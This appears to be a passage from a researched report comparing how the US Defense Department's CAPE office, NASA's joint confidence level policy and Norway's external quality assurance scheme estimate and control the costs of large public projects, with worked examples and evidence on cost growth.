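The US Department of Defense may not start full development or production of a major weapon until it has an independent estimate of the weapon's lifetime cost. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), which had 157 staff in 2023, either makes that estimate or approves another office's. By CAPE's own figures, cost growth on major programmes has fallen sharply since Congress created the office in 2009, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the estimates.

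### Why Congress created CAPE

The Pentagon had independent cost estimators before CAPE existed. CAPE's earliest predecessor dates from 1961, and by 2009 the Cost Analysis Improvement Group was making the independent estimates. The U.S. Congress' *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009* (2009) moved that group's staff into CAPE. Having independent estimators had not been enough, since officials disregarded their figure for the communications satellite in 2004.

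The law firm Gibson Dunn (2009) reported GAO's finding, a month before the Act, that 95 major weapon systems were $295 billion over their original budgets and on average two years late. Senator Levin blamed incentives, arguing that contractors and programme offices "have every reason to produce optimistic cost estimates" because programmes that look cheap are more likely to win approval. He also cited a Pentagon panel which found that optimistic budgets force the department to move money between programmes every year. These transfers disrupt schedules and add to costs, so a low estimate can make a weapon more expensive.

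The Act mainly strengthened the estimators' position. The President appoints CAPE's director with Senate confirmation, and the director can advise the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The Secretary must give CAPE timely access to any records it considers necessary, including classified and proprietary ones, so a service has no right to withhold data that would raise the independent estimate.

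### What the law requires

The rules are now in chapter 222 of title 10, the U.S. Code's *Independent Cost Estimation and Cost Analysis*. They apply to major defence acquisition programmes, which are the Pentagon's costliest weapon projects. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 of them. CAPE must conduct or approve an independent estimate before each of these decisions:

| Decision | What it allows |
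|---|---|
| Entry into engineering and manufacturing development (Milestone B) | Full development of the weapon |
| Low-rate or full-rate production | Building it in quantity |
| Certification after critical cost growth | Continuing a programme that has gone far over its baseline |
| A military construction contract above $500 million | Building a large base or facility |

For development and production, the estimate must cover the full life-cycle cost, including operations, support and trained personnel, whichever budget pays for them.

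CAPE can approve an estimate made by a military service's own cost agency instead of making one itself. The 2009 Act required CAPE to conduct the estimates itself, but only for programmes on which the Pentagon's acquisition chief took the decisions. In 2016 Congress extended the duty to all major programmes and added the words "or approve", as shown in *Amendments Relating to Independent Cost Estimation and Cost Analysis* on Wifcon, a federal contracting website. The service's cost agency is outside the programme office, but it is less independent than CAPE because it belongs to the service that wants the weapon.

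The official who decides whether a programme proceeds, called the milestone decision authority, must consider the independent estimate but need not adopt it. However, the 2009 Act required CAPE to agree, before development, that the programme's cost estimates were reasonable. This gave CAPE's director some leverage against a very low figure, but no power to set the budget.

Congress has also reduced the number of stages at which it requires an estimate. From 2016 a programme needed one before the technology maturation phase, which precedes full development. A design is easiest to alter at that early stage. The estimate had to identify the main cost drivers and test how sensitive the total was to them. Congress dropped the requirement for this early estimate in December 2024, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval*.

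Some expensive programmes use a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to take five years. The Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in the 23 middle-tier programmes that GAO reviewed. The requirement in chapter 222 covers only major defence acquisition programmes and their large subprogrammes. CAPE reports that newer legislation has led to procedures for maintaining cost estimating on other routes, but middle-tier programmes are not subject to the same statutory requirement.

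### From a percentage to a discussion of risk

The 2009 Act required CAPE and the military services to disclose the confidence level of each baseline estimate. They could budget at a level below 80 per cent (P80), such as P50, but they had to justify the choice in the decision papers and in a report to Congress.

The duty to justify a confidence level below 80 per cent lasted less than two years. In January 2011 Congress replaced it with a duty to ensure "a high degree of confidence" that the programme would not need a significant change to its budget. The Senate committee, in a report quoted in Wifcon's *Cost Estimates for Program Baselines and Contract Negotiations*, interpreted this as a confidence level of at least 50 per cent, and higher for programmes with a wide range of uncertainty. For the British railways in the first section, moving from 50 to 80 per cent confidence added about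 a third to the budget.

In 2016 Congress removed the requirement to state a confidence level altogether. Estimators must now discuss the risks, their possible effect on cost and ways to reduce them. They must also base estimates on actual past costs as far as practicable, which is an improvement because it brings in some of the outside view. But a discussion of risk is harder to check than a percentage, because Congress could later have compared the percentages with the share of programmes that stayed within their estimates.

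### One programme at a milestone

Suppose the Army wants 1,000 new missiles and the programme has reached Milestone B. (The missile and its costs are invented, but the procedure follows chapter 222.) CAPE's analysts ask for the Army's own estimate and the studies that support it. They can also consult a database of contractors' actual costs, which in 2023 held more than 40,000 cost and software reports on about 850 weapon programmes.

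The records that estimators can access may still be inaccurate. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the programme office for M-SHORAD Increment 3, an Army air-defence programme, found some technologies less mature than the contractors had reported. An estimator who accepted the contractors' ratings would probably have allowed too little for development.

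The Army estimates that developing and buying the missiles will cost $10 billion. CAPE estimates $12 billion, because testing took longer on earlier missiles. The two discuss the difference, and CAPE can criticise the Army's methods and say which estimate it supports. The milestone decision authority then chooses one for the baseline, the official plan against which Congress later measures cost growth. A 2016 provision, reproduced by Wifcon, lets the congressional defence committees ask for the independent estimate behind such a decision.

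Negotiators may not use the baseline figure when they agree a price with the contractor. Congress added this rule in 2011 because some officials had wanted to pay contractors based on the cautious budget estimate, which would have removed the contractor's reason to do better. Negotiators instead set a target from the contractor's proposal and past performance. If the baseline is $12 billion and the target is $11 billion, the programme keeps the other $1 billion for cost increases, extra missiles or work to reduce risk. British departments normally hold such money centrally. Leaving it with the programme, as the American rule does, makes it easier to pay for an overrun but also gives the programme more to spend.

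### Nunn-McCurdy breaches

A Nunn-McCurdy breach occurs when a programme's cost per unit grows past a legal threshold and the Pentagon has to notify Congress. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy proposed the rule in the 1980s. These are the thresholds that applied when CAPE reported its record in 2023:

| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
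| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense had to cancel the programme or certify that it should continue. Before certification, CAPE had to find the new unit cost reasonable. CAPE also makes or approves a new independent estimate before any certification.

Whether a programme breaches depends partly on which estimate became its baseline. Suppose the 1,000 missiles finally cost $12.6 billion. That is 26 per cent above the Army's estimate of $10 billion, which would be a critical breach, but only 5 per cent above CAPE's estimate of $12 billion, which would not be a breach.

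Buying fewer units can also cause a breach. Suppose the Army's $10 billion consists of $3 billion for development and $7 million for each of 1,000 missiles. If the Army buys only 500, the total falls to $6.5 billion, but the cost per missile rises from $10 million to $13 million. This 30 per cent increase is a critical breach even though every estimate was correct.

### CAPE's own record

Most of the published numbers come from *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023), which the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote for a congressional committee that had questioned CAPE's usefulness.

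| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between CAPE's and the services' estimates | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| Nunn-McCurdy breaches per year, before and after the Act | 6.25 | 2.27 |
| Median growth in acquisition cost, programmes approved in the ten years before and after the Act | 27% | 3% |
| Median growth in operating and support cost, programmes approved in the ten years before and the four years after | 39% | 5% |

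The smaller gap between the estimates is hard to interpret. The services may have become more realistic, which is CAPE's explanation, or CAPE may have moved towards the services. Both now draw on the same improved cost data, so they may also share more mistakes. Comparing each estimate with the final cost would help distinguish these possibilities, but the Pentagon's report compares the estimates only with each other. It also doesn't record how often decision-makers chose CAPE's figure.

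The fall in breaches is too large for a smaller portfolio to explain. Breaches fell by 64 per cent, while the number of major systems fell by about 15 per cent, from the 95 GAO counted in 2009 to the more than 80 CAPE counted in 2021. But some costly programmes now use the faster route, so the two periods may not cover the same kinds of work.

CAPE's most impressive claim is that median growth in acquisition cost fell from 27 to 3 per cent, but the newer programmes had less time to overrun. When the Pentagon reported in January 2023, programmes from the ten years before the Act were on average about 18 years past approval, and those from the ten years after it only about 8. If costs grew at a steady rate, a programme heading for 27 per cent after 18 years would have reached 12 per cent after 8. Age would then account for 15 of the 24 percentage points of improvement. This calculation is crude,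 because costs do not grow steadily, but it suggests that the true improvement is much smaller than the reported one. The report does not mention any adjustment for age.

The median also does not show the worst cases, such as the Sentinel nuclear missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* (2024), GAO found in 2023 that the projected costs of 14 of 35 selected programmes had risen by a total of $50 billion.

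Operating costs also look less favourable. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026) examined the Pentagon's reviews of 36 systems in the 2023 and 2024 financial years. Fourteen had critical growth, meaning their expected operating and support costs were at least 25 per cent above the latest independent estimate or 50 per cent above the original baseline. For three others, the services had no earlier estimate to compare. Some of the growth came from decisions to keep systems in service longer, which estimators could not be expected to predict. Even so, critical growth in 14 of 36 systems suggests that the Pentagon does not yet estimate these costs well. CAPE itself called its 5 per cent figure an early indication.

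CAPE also reports savings of more than $16 billion between 2010 and 2021 from contracts that cover several years of purchases. It calculates them by comparing the contract price with its estimate of what the department would have paid by buying one year at a time. Because the department never pays that second price, no one can check the estimate against it, and if the estimate is too high, the reported savings are too.

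### What else changed in 2009

Besides changing cost estimating, the Act introduced new requirements for assessing technology, building prototypes and keeping contractors in competition, and it created a director to oversee testing during development. Any of these changes could have reduced overruns, and because they all began together, comparing programmes before and after 2009 can't separate their effects.

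Congress also acted after a period of particularly high cost growth. Cost growth would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

CAPE's staffing did not closely track the improvement. Congress and the Pentagon had planned for 210 civilian staff, but the authorised number rose only from 124 in 2009 to 150 in 2011, then fell to 120 by 2020. A 2018 study by the research organisation RAND, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that CAPE lacked the people and data to do all its legally required cost tasks "or to do them with rigor". If the estimates did reduce overruns, CAPE's legal position and access to data may have mattered more than its staff size.

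Higher baselines would reduce measured cost growth without making any weapon cheaper, as the missile example shows. Estimators would still have succeeded, since Congress learns the true price sooner. But lower measured growth doesn't support the Pentagon's further claim that better estimates mean "less wasted resources". To test that claim, researchers would need to know whether realistic figures led the Pentagon to cancel or redesign poor programmes.

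### The attempt to abolish CAPE

In 2023 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have closed CAPE and repealed chapter 222, including the requirement for independent estimates. Members had complained that CAPE was not open enough and seldom talked to Congress about issues with major budgetary implications. The final act for the 2024 financial year kept the office.

Much of the hostility to CAPE probably comes from work other than its cost estimates. CAPE leads the annual review of the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, in which it recommends moving money between the services' programmes. In 2021 the average CAPE analyst presented alternatives affecting more than $1.5 billion of spending, up from $270 million ten years earlier. A service that loses money this way has reason to see CAPE as a rival, even if it has no objection to the cost estimates. Michael Payne, then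 CAPE's acting director and the nominee for the permanent post, acknowledged in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Payne* that people have often thought the office exceeded its mission. He promised to return it to its statutory duties.

CAPE's defenders reply that it only advises and has no weapon of its own to promote. The Biden White House called it "the backbone of DOD's analytical workforce" and credited it with reducing cost growth from 27 to 3 per cent, but the cost-growth figures are CAPE's own and so aren't independent evidence. CAPE's low cost is a better argument in its favour. Its budget was $67.9 million in 2023, while the Pentagon asked for $170 billion for procurement the next year. If CAPE helped to avoid a 1 per cent overrun on one $10 billion programme, the $100 million saved would exceed its budget for the year.

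Critics of the acquisition system also complain about delay. GAO reports that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and a full independent estimate can take many months. But GAO attributes the delays to problems such as immature technology and overly prescriptive requirements. Even a year of estimating would be a small part of the 12, and some of that work can run alongside the engineering. Cost reporting also burdens contractors, and Payne wanted to reduce the reporting to make it easier for new firms to sell to the Pentagon. That could increase competition, but CAPE would have less data for its later estimates.

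The complaints about budget influence are a reason to restrict CAPE's role in the spending review or move the cost estimators to a separate office, but a poor reason to repeal the requirement for independent estimates. Congress chose a milder remedy and ordered the Pentagon to set up an independent team to check CAPE's methods, assumptions and data. By September 2025, Congress had received no notice that the team existed. Payne agreed that the team should not report to CAPE's director.

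### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Speed has become the main aim of acquisition policy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul in November 2025, saying "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026). Under its strategy from the same month, the Pentagon would manage weapons in portfolios instead of one programme at a time, and would replace the analysis of alternatives, a study guided and reviewed by CAPE that compares ways to meet a military need.

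Congress supported much of this in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary* describes the existing system as "too slow, rigid, and bureaucratic" and says the act includes many reforms from an earlier bill, the SPEED Act. As introduced, that bill would also have amended CAPE's duties. The table lists this amendment only as a proposal because the act includes many of the bill's reforms, but not necessarily all.

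| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Abolish CAPE and repeal chapter 222 | Passed by the House in 2023, not enacted |
| End the independent estimate before technology maturation | Enacted, December 2024 |
| Replace the analysis of alternatives | Pentagon strategy, November 2025 |
| Stop requiring reports to Congress on growth in operating costs | Enacted, December 2025 |
| Amend CAPE's duties through the SPEED Act | Proposed in the bill as introduced |

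In May 2026, chapter 222 still required an independent estimate before development and production, but a legal requirement does not guarantee the staff to carry it out. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, which is separate from CAPE, to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Payne said CAPE had enough people for its existing duties, but its computer systems were antiquated and its expertise in construction costs was still developing.

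An independent estimate also comes too late if the Pentagon has already committed to a programme. In a June 2026 report quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?*, GAO found that the department has to secure long-range funding before it fully understands a programme's business case. By Milestone B, an official who receives a much higher estimate from CAPE may have to take money from other programmes or reopen a decision that the service considers settled.

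Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the estimates. The 2009 Act required CAPE to publish an annual assessment of the quality of the department's estimates, but chapter 222 no longer requires this. The Pentagon did not issue its usual comprehensive cost reports on major programmes for the 2024 financial year, so in 2026 GAO had to use some figures from December 2023. Congress has ended the reporting of operating-cost growth, so it will no longer routinely receive the comparison with independent estimates that revealed the 14 critical cases.

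## NASA's joint cost and schedule confidence level

NASA bases the budgets of its large projects on a computer simulation of cost and schedule together. Since 2009 it has aimed for a 70 per cent joint confidence level, meaning a budget and completion date that the project has a 70 per cent chance of meeting both. A spacecraft that stays within budget but launches a year late counts as a miss. At NASA the project team builds the simulation itself and a board reviews it, whereas the Pentagon relies on estimators outside the programme.

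### The rules

NASA first combined cost, schedule and probability in the 1960s, when engineers gave an optimistic, a pessimistic and a most likely figure for each task. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), the agency dropped the method in 1967 because the gain in accuracy did not justify the cost. In 2004 GAO recommended simulation, and NASA began to require 70 per cent confidence on cost alone. In 2009 it extended the requirement to include schedule.

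NASA (2024) sets out the current rules, which cover projects with a life-cycle cost above $250 million. GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual assessment of the agency's major projects, still names these rules as NASA's main project-management policy.

| Review | Over $250m | $1bn or more |
|---|---|---|
| Start of preliminary design | Separate ranges for cost and schedule | Joint analysis, budget at 70% |
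| Start of development | Joint analysis, budget at 70% | Joint analysis, budget at 70% |
| Critical design review | No update required | Update |
| Start of assembly and testing | No update required | Update if development cost is 5% or more over the commitment |
| New baseline after large cost growth | New joint analysis | New joint analysis |

NASA's *Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level (JCL) Requirements Updates* (2019) introduced the extra requirements for the largest projects. A programme that consists of a single project needs a joint analysis at the start of development, regardless of the project's cost. A programme of several linked projects does not need its own confidence level, although its chance of success may be much lower than that of any one project. If three projects each have a 70 per cent chance of being ready on time and their delays are unrelated, the chance that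 all three will be ready on time is only 34 per cent.

NASA sets two cost and schedule targets at the start of development. The agency baseline commitment, which NASA makes to Congress, is normally set at a 70 per cent joint confidence level. The management agreement, which the project manager works to, must normally be set at 50 per cent or more. The mission directorate, the NASA division responsible for the project, keeps the difference in funding and can move it to another project that needs it. The official who approves the project may accept a lower confidence level for either target but must record the reason.

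### From a schedule to a simulation

The project team starts with a schedule that shows which tasks must finish before others can begin. It then assigns costs to each task, separating those that are fixed, such as materials, from those that grow with the task's duration, such as salaries. The team enters a range for each duration and cost. It also lists specific risks, as in GAO's risk-driver method.

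A hypothetical satellite carries one instrument. One team builds the instrument while another builds the spacecraft, and a third then assembles and tests the satellite. The instrument costs $60 million in materials plus $4 million a month, and the spacecraft costs $50 million in materials plus $2.5 million a month. Assembly costs $5 million a month, and the project office costs $1 million a month throughout. The instrument has a 20 per cent chance of failing a vibration test, which would add six months and $10 million in repairs.

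Here is the plan beside one run of the Monte Carlo simulation, in which the instrument fails its test:

| Part | Plan | One simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 30 months, $180m | 39 months, $226m |
| Spacecraft | 32 months, $130m | 34 months, $135m |
| Assembly and testing | 18 months, $90m | 21 months, $105m |
| Project office | 50 months, $50m | 60 months, $60m |
| Whole project | 50 months, $450m | 60 months, $526m |

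The instrument is nine months late but delays assembly by only seven, because the plan gave it two months to spare. The late finish also raises the cost of the project office. A simulation of cost alone would leave out this link between schedule and cost.

The computer makes thousands of such runs and plots each one as a point, with the date along the bottom and the cost up the side. The joint confidence level of any budget and date is the share of points that fall within both:

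joint confidence level = runs that meet both targets ÷ all runs

### Why a joint 70 per cent costs more

Suppose 10,000 simulation runs give an average cost of $500 million and an average duration of 56 months, with standard deviations of $100 million and 8 months. For simplicity, assume that both follow bell curves, although real costs have a longer upper tail. If the correlation between cost and duration is 0.6, the project has only about a 14 per cent chance of staying within both the $450 million and the 50 months originally planned.

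The P70 for cost is $552 million, and the P70 for duration is 60 months. Only about 5,700 of the 10,000 runs meet both targets, because some finish on time but overspend and others stay within budget but finish late. A manager who adopts both targets and assumes a 70 per cent chance of success would therefore be overestimating it. The size of the overestimate depends on how strongly cost and duration are correlated.

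| Correlation between cost and duration | Joint level if each is set at 70% | Level each needs for a joint 70% | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 84% | $598m |
| 0.6 | 57% | 80% | $584m |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | $552m |

At a correlation of 0.6, NASA would therefore promise Congress $584 million and 63 months. A joint confidence level of 50 per cent requires about $535 million and 59 months, so the project manager would receive $535 million and the directorate would hold the other $49 million.

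Many other pairs of cost and schedule targets give 70 per cent. NASA could promise $561 million and 66 months instead, which would cut the budget by $23 million without changing the satellite. A "70 per cent" budget therefore has meaning only with its schedule.

### Correlation between the parts

Projects must also enter correlations between the parts of the estimate. Costs often rise together because a shortage of engineers or optimistic estimating affects many parts at once. If the model omits these correlations, high draws for some parts cancel low draws for others, and the total looks more certain than it is.

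For n parts with the same standard deviation s and the same correlation r between each pair, the standard deviation of the total is

s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose the satellite has 16 parts, each with an average cost of $31.25 million and a standard deviation of $12.5 million. If the correlation between the costs of any two parts is only 0.2, the standard deviation of the total is $100 million, as above, compared with $50 million if the costs are uncorrelated.

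| Confidence in the cost, according to a model with no correlation | Budget | Actual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $526m | 60% |
| 95% | $582m | 79% |

The error is worst at the high percentiles. A manager who thinks the chance of exceeding $582 million is 5 per cent actually faces a chance of about 21 per cent. The schedule network accounts for some of the correlation, because one delay raises several costs, but the team has to use its judgement to estimate the rest.

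### A reviewed self-estimate

The project manager is responsible for the model, and the team supplies its schedule, ranges and risks. At the time of the 2015 audit, a standing review board of outside experts normally received the model 60 days before the review. The board's cost and schedule analysts came from an office that the agency funded centrally. The official who approved the project did not test the model, so the board was the main safeguard.

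The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the boards' work varied widely. Technical members of one board spent a "couple of hours" on a model, while those of another spent several days. NASA gave them no formal training in the method, and some chairs did not expect projects to do anything in particular with the board's results. The software kept no record of changes, so a board couldn't tell whether a team had kept adjusting its risks to get an acceptable answer.

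Project assessments have since become less independent in one respect. NASA's *Policy Documents, Decision Memos, and Corrective Action Plans* lists an October 2015 memo that made the directorates and centres carrying out projects accountable for arranging the projects' independent assessment. By GAO's test of whether the sponsor can influence the estimators, this arrangement is less independent than using a central office, even if the board's members are outsiders.

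A full independent estimate can catch risks the team has missed. Managers of LADEE, a small lunar orbiter, struggled to get a complete list of risks because team members were too confident about their own parts. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser, drew on earlier missions to make a separate estimate, which added $27 million and eight months to the planned commitment. LADEE's development still cost 12 per cent more than its baseline.

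### Did estimates improve?

The early results looked very good. By August 2015, ten projects with a joint analysis had launched, and their development costs had grown by an average of less than 2 per cent. In the decade before the policy, 17 of 20 large projects had gone over budget, and average growth was 53 per cent.

However, three of the ten analyses were for projects that had already received a new baseline. The Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover, is listed with a 3 per cent overrun, but it cost 83 per cent more than its 2006 baseline. NASA's cost analysts also pointed out that most of the ten were relatively small and simple. Average growth had already been falling for decades, from 240 per cent in the 1970s. The managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that finished 17 per cent under budget, credited early work on risks, mature technology and stable leadership, not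 the joint analysis.

Prince (2019) made a more careful comparison in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*. Prince, who managed a cost office at a NASA centre, started with 65 missions and had enough data to measure growth for 38. He measured it from each project's own estimate at the preliminary design review, shortly before approval for development.

| Average growth | 13 missions with a joint analysis | 25 missions without |
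|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Total cost up to launch | 21.9% | 24.2% |
| Development schedule | 29.1% | 27.7% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the test was weak, since average growth in development cost would have had to differ by about 22 percentage points to reach significance. The grouping is also debatable. The 13 missions with a joint analysis include the Mars Science Laboratory, whose early estimate predates the policy and whose development cost grew by 121 per cent. The 25 without one include Landsat 8, which did have a joint analysis according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. Removing the Mars Science Laboratory and moving Landsat 8 to the other group changes the averages to 18 per cent with a joint analysis and 29 per cent without. That is more favourable to the policy, but the difference is still well within the range of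 chance. Missing data could bias the result in the policy's favour, since the missions Prince dropped include ICESat-2, an Earth-observing satellite whose development budget NASA had to raise by 37 per cent.

The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. For the 15 missions on which Prince had both figures, cost growth averaged 26 per cent from the project's own estimate but 12 per cent from NASA's commitment, which includes the reserve held above the project level. The policy seems to have increased NASA's commitments, as a simple uplift would, rather than improved project teams' estimates.

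### Have 70 per cent of projects met their commitments?

If the method is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of projects approved at that level should meet both their budget and schedule. More than 70 per cent should meet the budget alone, and about 80 per cent would in the satellite example. No source gives a complete list of confidence levels and outcomes, but three partial tests are possible.

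Five of the ten projects in the 2015 audit stayed within their development budgets. If each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of five or fewer successes would be only about 3 per cent. But three of the five overruns were 6 per cent or less, which suggests that the budgets were only slightly too low.

The schedule results are worse. The audit listed expected dates for the 12 projects then in development, and GAO's 2026 assessment gives the year in which each finished. Seven finished in a later calendar year than expected, so at most five of the 12 were on time. The late projects included the Space Launch System rocket and its ground systems, both due in 2018 and finished in 2022. These two are not really separate tests because they had to be ready together, but counting them as one still leaves at most five of 11 on time.

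The latest evidence comes from the four projects that finished development during GAO's 2026 review. The table compares them with their original baselines.

| Project | Change in development cost | Change in schedule |
|---|---|---|
| IMAP, a probe studying the edge of the solar system | −4% | 3 months early |
| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | +47% | 2.8 years late |
| Orion, a crew capsule | +51% | 3.0 years late |
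| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, a quiet supersonic aircraft | +64% | 3.8 years late |

Only IMAP met its commitment. Four projects are a very small sample, and late projects stay in development for longer, but all three tests point the same way. NASA's large projects probably meet their cost commitments about half the time and their joint cost and schedule commitments less often, despite the nominal 70 per cent confidence level.

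### A few projects dominate the total

The 18 projects in GAO's current portfolio have overrun their original development budgets by $4.7 billion, or 16 per cent, and Orion accounts for 73 per cent of that overrun. Without Orion, the overrun is $1.3 billion on a baseline of $22 billion, or just under 6 per cent. These figures understate the eventual cost growth, because many of the projects are unfinished and new ones rarely overrun in their first year.

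GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports a similar pattern over a longer period. Most major projects completed since 2009 avoided significant cost overruns, but three of 53 accounted for almost half of the total overrun. So the policy could work for most projects and still leave NASA short of money.

NASA's central reserves are less useful for a programme like Orion, whose $3.5 billion overrun is about six times the baseline development cost of IMAP. The NASA Office of Inspector General accordingly questioned whether the 50 and 70 per cent confidence levels suit single-project programmes that cannot draw on other projects in the same portfolio. A higher confidence level would help only if the simulation models the worst outcomes realistically.

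### Weak inputs

The auditors examined nine of the 22 analyses in depth and found significant weaknesses in five. Some teams had left out an obvious risk. The first analysis for OCO-2, a satellite that measures carbon dioxide, included no launch-vehicle risk, even though the satellite was due to fly on the type of rocket whose failure had destroyed its predecessor. When that type of rocket failed again on another mission, NASA had to switch rockets. The satellite's life-cycle cost rose from $350 million to $468 million, and its planned launch moved back by two years.

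In other cases the team listed the right risks but underestimated them. ICESat-2's managers identified 49 risks, yet understated the effect of schedule uncertainty by about $120 million. They had based their uncertainty ranges on interviews with team members, few of whom understood what the ranges meant. The review board offered data on overruns in similar projects, but the team chose not to use them, so its simulation still relied on the inside view.

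Several projects also set a confidence level to match their base estimate, when they should have worked out the budget that 70 per cent confidence required. The managers of a $300 million upgrade to NASA's satellite ground stations thought their funding should not differ much from the base estimate. The project went $346 million over its budget and 27 months past its deadline.

Even with good inputs, the joint analysis would do little about some causes of overrun, such as unstable annual funding. The auditors considered 14 common causes and judged that the analysis had a significant effect on three and some effect on six. NASA replied that politicians had become less willing to revise the budgets of projects that had gone through the analysis. That would be a benefit, but the auditors gave no figures for it.

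NASA accepted seven of the eight recommendations, including requirements to use historical data and model every relevant risk. It rejected a proposal for the software to log changes to the inputs, and offered to work with the suppliers on other ways to organise and check them. The auditors agreed this might work but still wanted the log. They were right, because a reviewer cannot tell from tidier inputs whether the team changed them after seeing the result.

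### Old analyses and lower levels

A joint confidence level is valid only for the day the team runs the model. GAO has argued for regular updates, but some projects told its auditors that an analysis took several months of work. The NASA Office of Inspector General thought the method was most useful at the time for setting the first baseline. NASA's 2019 changes are a reasonable compromise because they require updates only from projects of $1 billion or more, where a mistake costs most. A $900 million project can still go from approval to launch on one analysis unless it needs a new baseline.

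Approvals below 70 per cent are harder to assess. The rules let officials choose a lower level if they justify it in the decision memorandum, which is sensible for a mission with a fixed launch window or an unusually certain design. But a project approved at 55 per cent should miss its commitment more often than one approved at 70 per cent, and counting it as a failed 70 per cent forecast would make the method look less accurate than it is. A calibration test would need to compare each outcome with the level in that project's memorandum. It would also need to keep measuring against the original commitment after a new baseline is set, as GAO does, because otherwise the worst forecasts would drop out of the record.

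## Norway's external quality assurance of state projects

Norway has required outside consultants to check the cost of large state projects since 2000. Before Parliament votes on a project, the consultants make a second estimate, and Parliament normally sets a budget that the project has about an 85 per cent chance of staying within. About three quarters of finished projects have stayed within their budgets, but most of their cost growth seems to happen before Parliament sets a budget.

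The scheme followed a series of badly managed projects in the 1980s and 1990s. A government working group examined 11 projects, found that 8 had overrun, and recommended standard estimating methods and external review. *The Norwegian state project model* (Hanssen, 2025) lists growing scope and rising planning and contract costs as the main problems the group found.

### Two checkpoints

The first review, QA1, comes before the Cabinet chooses a concept, the basic type of solution. The responsible ministry must compare doing nothing with at least two fundamentally different alternatives, such as a bridge and a better ferry service. The ministry analyses their costs and benefits and gives a P50 and a P85 for the cost of each. Consultants then check the work. Their check takes four to six months for a normal project, according to NTNU Concept's *Dagens ordning*. Norway added this review in 2005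 because officials had come to see the choice of concept as the state's most important decision about a project.

The second review, QA2, was introduced in 2000 and takes place just before Parliament votes. By then the agency that will build the project has a management plan, a full base estimate and at least two possible contract strategies. The consultants examine these, analyse the uncertainty, produce their own cost estimate and recommend a budget. Parliament doesn't have to follow their advice.

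QA2 originally covered projects of NOK 500 million or more, and the threshold rose to NOK 750 million in 2011. Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The State project model* (2025), both reviews now apply to projects above NOK 1 billion, or NOK 300 million for digital projects. The lower digital threshold makes sense because IT has the worst record of extreme overruns. The ministry can waive QA1 for a project with no real alternatives, but it grants no exemptions from QA2.

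The government stops projects much more often after the first review (QA1) than after the second (QA2). By Hanssen's count, it had rejected or shelved 71 of the 128 projects that reached QA1 and 29 of the 237 that reached QA2. Some of the shelved projects may return, and the count does not include how many the consultants had opposed. But if the reviews did help to stop poor projects, studies of cost overruns would miss that benefit, because unbuilt projects have no final cost.

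### How the ministry hires the consultants

The Ministry of Finance chooses the consultants by competition. According to NTNU Concept's *The State Project Model for large investment projects*, the ministry signed the current framework agreement with seven consortia in September 2023. Consultants who have already worked on a project cannot review it, so none of them assesses their own estimate. The rule covers only that project, so a firm might still hope for other work from the same agency.

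The Ministry of Finance and the ministry responsible for the project jointly commission each review. This gives the project's ministry some influence over the reviewers, but less than if it hired them alone. The Ministry of Finance has a stronger interest in catching estimates that are too low, and consultants who want more reviews have to keep the Ministry of Finance satisfied.

The consultants work from the agency's documents and base estimate, so QA2 seems closer to a thorough review with a second figure than to a full independent estimate. It may also miss work the agency left out. The consultants normally have no role during construction. Ministries can order further analysis, as they did for the first phase of the new government offices in Oslo. *Byggetrinn 1 Nytt regjeringskvartal* (Rosseland, Berntsen and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the cost and uncertainty of that phase.

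### How an estimate becomes two budgets

Parliament adopts the larger budget, called the cost frame, and the agency works to a smaller one, the steering frame:

cost frame = P85 − the value of the reduction list

steering frame = P50

The reduction list contains cuts that the agency could make during construction without defeating the project's purpose, such as a simpler roadside rest area. The agency ranks and prices them in advance.

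Suppose the roads agency and its reviewers agree on these invented figures for a new road:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base estimate | NOK 2.0bn |
| P50, which becomes the steering frame | NOK 2.2bn |
| P85 | NOK 2.6bn |
| Reduction list | NOK 0.1bn |
| Cost frame | NOK 2.5bn |

If the road is forecast to cost NOK 2.4 billion, the agency needs the ministry's consent to spend the NOK 200 million above its steering frame. If the forecast reaches NOK 2.55 billion, the agency should make at least NOK 50 million of the listed cuts. Otherwise the government has to ask Parliament for a larger frame.

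The ministry may not already have the NOK 300 million between the two frames. For roads, railways and defence, it must find the money within its existing allocation, so an overrun on one road may delay another. For other projects that need a special allocation, the proposal must state who may decide to use the difference. Like NASA's two targets, the two frames give the agency a reason to aim for the P50 and give Parliament a safer figure, but Norway's frames cover only cost.

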